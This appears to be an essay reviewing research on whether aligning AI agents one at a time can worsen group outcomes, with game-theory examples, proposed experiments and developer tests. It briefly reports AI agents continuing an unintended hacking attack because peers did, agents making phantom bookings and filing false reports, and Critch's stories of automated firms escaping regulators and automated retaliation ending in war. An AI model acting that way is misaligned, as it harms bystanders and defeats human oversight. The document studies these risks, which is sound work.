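*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) reports an experiment with ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, in six games. The experiment varied how many of the other agents' past actions each agent could see. Agents imitated the others in five games and did the opposite in the sixth, which was about going to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded.

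Imitation makes actions strategic complements, so one agent's contribution should encourage others to contribute. In the bar game, actions are strategic substitutes, so if one agent stays at home out of consideration, another may take its place. These results suggest that reversals are more likely in congestion problems than in public goods games, at least with this model.

Imitation can also spread bad behaviour. In the public goods game, the group did best when agents couldn't see what individual members had done, because seeing more encouraged free riding. An aligned agent in such a group might set a good example, or its example might be outnumbered by bad ones. Ilami and Heydari gave all their agents the same instructions, so they did not test which would happen.

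*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that if a prompt gives a group target and a number of rounds, agents may divide the target equally and so look cooperative even if they ignore everyone else. The paper proposes comparing each agent's choices with its exact best response to partners whose behaviour never changes. Without such a check, a study could miss a reversal because its agents were following a default instead of responding strategically.

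### The experiment still missing

Of these studies, only Faulkner and colleagues' includes groups in which one agent's disposition varies, the others stay neutral, and welfare is the group's total harvest. However, that agent is the leader, which also sets the group's policy and reports on everyone's harvest. None of the studies does the same for an ordinary member of a fixed group. The nearest equivalent outside language models is Peysakhovich and Lerer's work on simple learners in stag hunts, where aligning one agent helped, as theory predicts for those games.

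A direct experiment would use at least one game in which theory predicts a reversal and one in which it doesn't. The three-link road network is a good candidate for the first game. Total travel time there should rise from 2.09 to 2.9 when the company that routes half the traffic goes from selfish to almost fully aligned. The public goods game could be the comparison, since selfish players have no reason to react to another player's contribution.

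The researchers would raise, in several steps, the weight that one agent gives to others' payoffs. They would also need to check, in separate choices that the agent makes alone, that it gives up more of its own payoff for others as the weight rises. Otherwise they might only be testing how the model interprets a word like "altruistic".

Each version should run twice, once with the other agents repeating actions recorded before the change and once with them free to respond. The difference between the two runs is the response effect. The welfare total should include buyers and bystanders. The runs should last long enough for the other agents to finish adapting.

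The choice of game also determines how many runs an experiment needs. In the market with three selfish rivals, full alignment lowers welfare by 0.3%. If random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 5%, researchers would need about 4,400 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting that loss. In the road network, the predicted increase in travel time is 39%, so a handful of runs would be enough.

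## What follows for aligning AI systems one at a time

A developer can retrain its own model, but not the rival models, customers and laws that the model will meet. Most alignment work is therefore piecemeal, improving one system while everything else stays as it is. The reversals in traffic, markets and repeated games suggest an argument against relying on this approach:

1. Some agents and institutions will stay misaligned with welfare.
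2. They respond to what a better aligned agent does.
3. Their responses can cost the group more than the improvement gained.
4. Developers can't tell in advance when this will happen.
5. So improving one system gives no assurance of improving the whole.

### How well the premises hold up

Some agents will very likely stay misaligned. Großmann argues that nobody can guarantee a complex system's alignment across all the conditions it will meet, and that even very rare failures add up when a system runs millions of times. But there is reason to expect misaligned agents even without accepting that claim. If every developer built agents that served their users perfectly, most of those agents would still not be aligned with collective welfare, because each would put its own user ahead of everyone else.

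There is also good evidence that others respond. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of response to a newly released system: people change their habits, organisations revise their procedures, and other algorithms retrain. They call AI research solipsistic when it treats the world as a passive source of data.

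AI agents also respond to each other's misconduct. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack but carried on, and one gave "peers doing it" as a reason. Agents that imitate bad behaviour may also imitate good behaviour, so their responses don't always make the outcome worse. Some agents, such as selfish players in a public goods game, don't respond at all.

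Proofs in several models show that others' responses to a better-aligned agent can outweigh the direct gain from aligning it, but no experiment has shown this cleanly for language-model agents. Trivedi and colleagues imagine an evening in 2027 when three reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants overbook in response, pricing algorithms react to the apparent demand, and tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants. The story is an example of better alignment making the collective outcome worse only if "better aligned" means more faithful to one's principal. A system that cared about welfare wouldn't hold tables that nobody will use. The same is true of two of the paper's real cases, recommendation algorithms that polarise users and pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high.

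They also argue that a system undermines itself when it exploits patterns in past data, because others adapt and the patterns disappear. This explains why a system may do worse after release than in tests, but it doesn't show that the world is worse off than it would have been without the system.

Whether developers can predict a reversal depends on the setting. Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that they can: nobody has observed how people react to a system that has never existed, people may react to the prediction itself, and reactions can combine in too many ways to model. These obstacles are serious for a general assistant with a billion users, but less so for a fleet of cars, where Yi and Wei's test requires only the road network and the existing traffic.

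Some cases are hard to predict even with a good model. In the oligopoly example, full alignment gives a better collective outcome than selfishness when the aligned firm has two rivals, who cancel 50% of its extra output, but a worse one when it has three, who cancel 60%. A developer would have to measure the rivals' response to within a few percentage points to know which case applied. A mistake would do little harm here because the two options are nearly equal, but it would be dangerous where the loss is large and still hard to foresee.

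### No assurance is different from expected harm

The premises imply that aligning AI systems one at a time does not guarantee a better collective outcome. This is a weak conclusion, because the same is true of a new medicine or a new road. To show that piecemeal alignment does harm on average, we would need to know how often it makes the collective outcome worse, and by how much.

Suppose a share p of improvements turn out to be reversals that cost L on average, while the others gain G. Alignment does harm on average only if

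pL > (1 − p)G.

If one improvement in five is a reversal and the others each gain 2, the average reversal would have to cost more than 8.

Nobody has measured p for real AI systems. In Sourbut and colleagues' random games, welfare rose on average as agents became more faithful to their principals. Better alignment may help less in real groups, because markets have built-in conflicts of interest and people may have adjusted a group until its members' faults cancel out, like those of the two advisers. It is therefore reasonable to presume that aligning an agent better will help if nobody has tuned the agents to each other, but that presumption is weaker for a team that people have adjusted around a known fault.

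Better alignment most plausibly increases expected harm when it leads people to use a system more widely. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, the AI researcher David Krueger calls this the ditch of danger. Companies have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and companies deploy it because most of the risk falls on others.

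A constructed example shows the shape of the ditch. A system behaves well with probability a. Deploying it earns the company 10 if it behaves well, and costs the company 5 and outsiders 30 if it doesn't:

| Chance of good behaviour | Company's expected profit from deploying | Does it deploy? | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.5 | no | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | yes | −17 |
| 0.6 | 4 | yes | −8 |
| 0.8 | 7 | yes | 1 |
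| 0.9 | 8.5 | yes | 5.5 |

Raising a from 0.3 to 0.4 improves the system but makes the outcome much worse, because the company starts deploying once a exceeds 1/3, while welfare is positive only above 7/9. If the company had to compensate outsiders, it would wait until a reached 7/9, and better alignment would never lower welfare. The example also gives a reason to keep improving a system that people already use, since every increase in a after deployment raises welfare.

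*Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, which condenses a report by Krueger and the AI researcher Andrew Critch, raises a related worry that progress in aligning one system with one person could speed up the release of powerful AI into a world unprepared for many such systems interacting.

### Alignment first or cooperation first

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argues that aligning or shutting down particular systems may not prevent a catastrophe, because some processes continue no matter which agents carry them out. For example, if one member of a group walking to a restaurant wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to change the whole group's destination than to keep one person from reaching the restaurant.

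In Critch's main story, companies automate their management because those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, regulators lose track of them, and they eventually use up resources that people need to survive. If one company held back, its competitors would take its place, much as selfish drivers fill the space that altruists leave. As Critch tells it, aligning one company doesn't help, but it doesn't make matters worse either. The story therefore supports the conclusion that aligning systems one at a time doesn't guarantee a good collective outcome, but it isn't an example of a reversal.

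Critch considers work on individual agents complementary to reducing competitive pressure, and thinks both are arguably necessary. He doesn't assume that research on many agents is safe either. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he scored fields by how much they help humanity survive, giving learning people's preferences 1 out of 10 and training many agents together only 2. He calls the scores entirely subjective. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he argues more generally that no technical field is certain to help humanity regardless of how others apply its results.

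Others draw similar conclusions from different starting points. Carichon and colleagues want researchers to treat alignment with human values, with users' preferences and with task objectives as interdependent, because the social setting can change all three. Großmann argues that aligned agents don't necessarily form an aligned group, or aligned groups an aligned society, so people have to establish alignment again at each level. He wants alignment to complement political and institutional measures, and warns against delaying those measures until alignment is solved. Trivedi and colleagues put cooperation first, meaning the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones.

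On the other side, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes perhaps the strictest position. In a statement that Großmann quotes, it calls for all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. Trivedi and colleagues trace another argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that one well-aligned system is easier to keep safe than many systems that can race, collude or deadlock. They reply that even a single system has to deal with people, institutions and other algorithms once it is in use, so its designers can only postpone the problem of interaction.

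The strongest case for putting single-agent alignment first came from researchers who replied to Critch's stories. They pointed out that the automated companies in those stories do things their own shareholders would hate. A chief executive that was truly aligned with its board would explain where events were heading and ask what to do. Aligned advisers would also warn governments, and the few governments that control most of the world's computing power could agree to slow down. People could also ask AI systems they trust to help design better ways to cooperate.

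These critics also doubted that those who behave decently would quickly fall behind their competitors. Suppose one company reinvests 99% of its income, while another spends more on people's needs and reinvests 95%. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the second company will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time the first has grown 10,000-fold, so it falls behind by less than a third.

This calculation assumes that caring for people costs only a few percent. It costs more if the system has to wait for human approval in a market where contracts go to the fastest company. A board might then reluctantly tell its faithful system to stop asking for approval, even though it would prefer that all boards agree to keep that step. The system could warn its own board, but it couldn't make the other boards join such an agreement.

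The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether faithful agents would solve their coordination problems before competition did lasting damage. The available experiments give some reason to doubt that they would. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, teams of agents often failed to coordinate even when their users' wishes were compatible, though the fixes that worked didn't require a new theory of cooperation. It seems sensible to treat single-agent alignment as necessary for trusting AI systems to negotiate, and to test separately whether they negotiate well.

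### Why the argument is no case for misalignment

Even a developer that expected a reversal would often have good reason to align its system, because a powerful misaligned agent can do irreversible harm. Suppose a group produces 100 units a year for 20 years, but a misaligned system has a 1% chance each year of ending production permanently. The group can expect about 1,803 units instead of 2,000. Aligning the system would be worthwhile even if other agents' responses then reduced the group's output by 9% every year.

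This argument doesn't settle every case, because interactions can also end in disaster. In another of Critch's stories, two countries try to deter each other by each building a system that detects attacks and automatically retaliates with full force. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. So the possibility of irreparable harm is a reason both to align powerful agents and to examine how they will interact.

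A second reply to the argument, that known reversals are small, holds only in some cases. The loss was under 1% in the market with three rivals and in the emissions example, and Brown's bound limits the harm from altruistic drivers. But the loss was much larger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the three-link road network and the game where the learning agents drifted apart. Losses tend to be small when everyone adjusts a little, and larger when an arrangement such as mutual deterrence breaks down.

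An aligned agent can avoid some reversals by foreseeing how others will respond, but foresight isn't always enough. In the oligopoly example, the aligned firm would also have to commit to its output, because its rivals wouldn't believe a mere announcement.

Leaving a fault in place because it offsets another works only while the other fault lasts. In the earlier example, two advisers' errors of +1 and −1 cancel. Suppose that each month there is a 10% chance that the second adviser is replaced by a new one, who is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. For the first six months, leaving the first adviser's error alone gives the lower expected squared error. From the seventh month, correcting it does.

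This reasoning is also open to abuse. A polluting monopolist can defend its high prices as environmental policy. In the earlier example, that defense is correct if each unit does 0.5 of damage, but the monopolist would say the same at 0.1, when breaking up the monopoly would help. Outsiders who can't measure the damage can't tell an honest claim from an excuse. If a developer keeps a fault for this reason, it should at least name the other fault it offsets and set a date for correcting both.

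### What a developer could do

A developer can test a new model among agents that are free to respond, including some that are less aligned. In the three-link road network, suppose the developer of the company's routing system, which controls half the traffic, changes it from selfish to fully aligned. In a test that replays the other drivers' old routes, total travel time falls slightly, from 2.09 to 2.0875, because the company's fleet takes a few more cars off the congested link. When the other drivers can change their routes, total travel time rises to 2.9, so a developer who relied on the replay would have approved a change that makes traffic worse.

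Trivedi and colleagues call a test "dynamic" if the situations in it depend on how others adapt to the system being tested. They require that the other participants adapt strategically and realistically, that the tester state which kind of equilibrium the score refers to, and that scores be comparable across runs and across groups of participants. They judge that no existing method meets all these requirements. Carichon and colleagues also call for simulations and benchmarks of this kind.

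The result of the test also depends on how many of the agents are aligned, as it did in the market with eleven firms. Testing several proportions would show whether the collective outcome recovers as more agents are aligned or stays worse.

After release, the developer can measure how others respond, for example by introducing the new model in some randomly chosen towns or markets and comparing total welfare between places. Comparing users within one town would miss the harm, because people with the old and the new model share the same roads. The comparison should run long enough to capture slow responses. Trivedi and colleagues note that an AI system may change within days, while organisations and laws take months or years.

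Data can mislead when the system influences it. In the research on predictive policing that Großmann describes, extra police sent to a district observe more crime there, so the system sends even more police. A developer that judged its model only by data the model generates could make the same mistake.

Training can also make an agent's cooperation depend on what others do. An agent that always cooperates invites exploitation, but one that answers every defection in kind can turn a single mistake into an endless feud. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose an agent copies its partner's last move, except that it forgives a defection with probability f. A selfish partner with discount factor δ will keep cooperating if

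f ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ).

At δ = 0.9, the agent can forgive up to 26% of defections. If two such agents each forgive 25%, an accidental defection leads to an average of three retaliations before cooperation resumes.

Conditional cooperation requires an agent to recognise its partner and remember what that partner did. Trivedi and colleagues observe that interactions between AI systems are often anonymous or go through intermediaries, and that an owner can retrain a system or hide behind a shell company. Conditional cooperation is therefore more useful where agents have lasting identities. A developer should train the agent to tell a hostile act from an error, because a condition that is too strict would lose much of the benefit of cooperating.

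Credible commitments help when an aligned agent would otherwise keep adjusting to others. The company in the road network could publish a rule that keeps its cars on the second link, and let outsiders check that it follows the rule. The automatic war shows why it is better to commit to actions that do little damage if a false alarm sets them off or circumstances change while the commitment is still in force.

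Several developers could change their systems together, which removes the dip if enough of them take part. They could agree on how much weight their systems give to others' payoffs but still build and test them separately, so the systems need not be identical. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that agents that share a weakness can all fail at once, and that their shared mistake looks like agreement to a human overseer. Developers would still need to monitor what happens when one of them leaves the agreement, because that could put the rest back in the harmful range.

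### Changing the rules instead

Sometimes it is easier to change the rules of interaction than the agents. In the oligopoly example, a per-unit subsidy made the aligned firm harmless, and compensation for outsiders removed the ditch of danger. Both rules corrected the incentives of an agent that the developer couldn't retrain.

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* compares changing a group's rules with using a more capable model. It defines an institution as a set of rules about who sees and reports what, which reports count, how the group updates its shared record, and how decision-makers see that record. In one task, language-model agents had to find the right answer among 12 by combining 16 clues. When three agents saw two clues each, the group was right 26% of the time. When four agents saw four different clues each, and a rule checked their reports before adding them to a shared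 table, the group was always right. Small models with working rules scored 58 percentage points higher than a model about nine times their size without such rules, because the larger model couldn't infer the clues it never received.

A simulation of misaligned agents is more relevant to reversals. Some agents could report false answers that served their private interests, and auditors could check reports and punish lies. Auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5% and cut the rate at which private interests captured the decision from 68% to 40%. Audits also helped more than the next step up in capability did. But when auditors couldn't tell whether a report was false, punishment had no effect at any of the four severity levels.

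These results have important limits. The simulated agents followed a programmed rule for adapting. When Llama and Mistral models took the role of reporters, they made no false reports in 2,400 decisions, so the audits had nothing to deter. In three other tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the rules because it could do the same work unaided, while DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot. The study supports checking whether violations are visible before relying on sanctions. But it never varies how aligned the agents are, so it doesn't show that better rules do more good than better alignment.

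A developer rarely controls the rules alone, although one that runs a marketplace for agents can require lasting identities, limit requests or charge for congestion. Governments have more options. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) considers both locking down what agents may do and letting general-purpose agents take part in governance shared by several authorities. A locked-down system is easier to test because its agents can respond in fewer ways, but this also makes them less useful.

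New rules can also cause reversals. A pollution tax equal to the damage lowers welfare when the polluter is already a monopolist, and heavier penalties can lead inspectors to check less often. Anyone who changes a rule should therefore test it as they would a new model, among agents that are free to respond.
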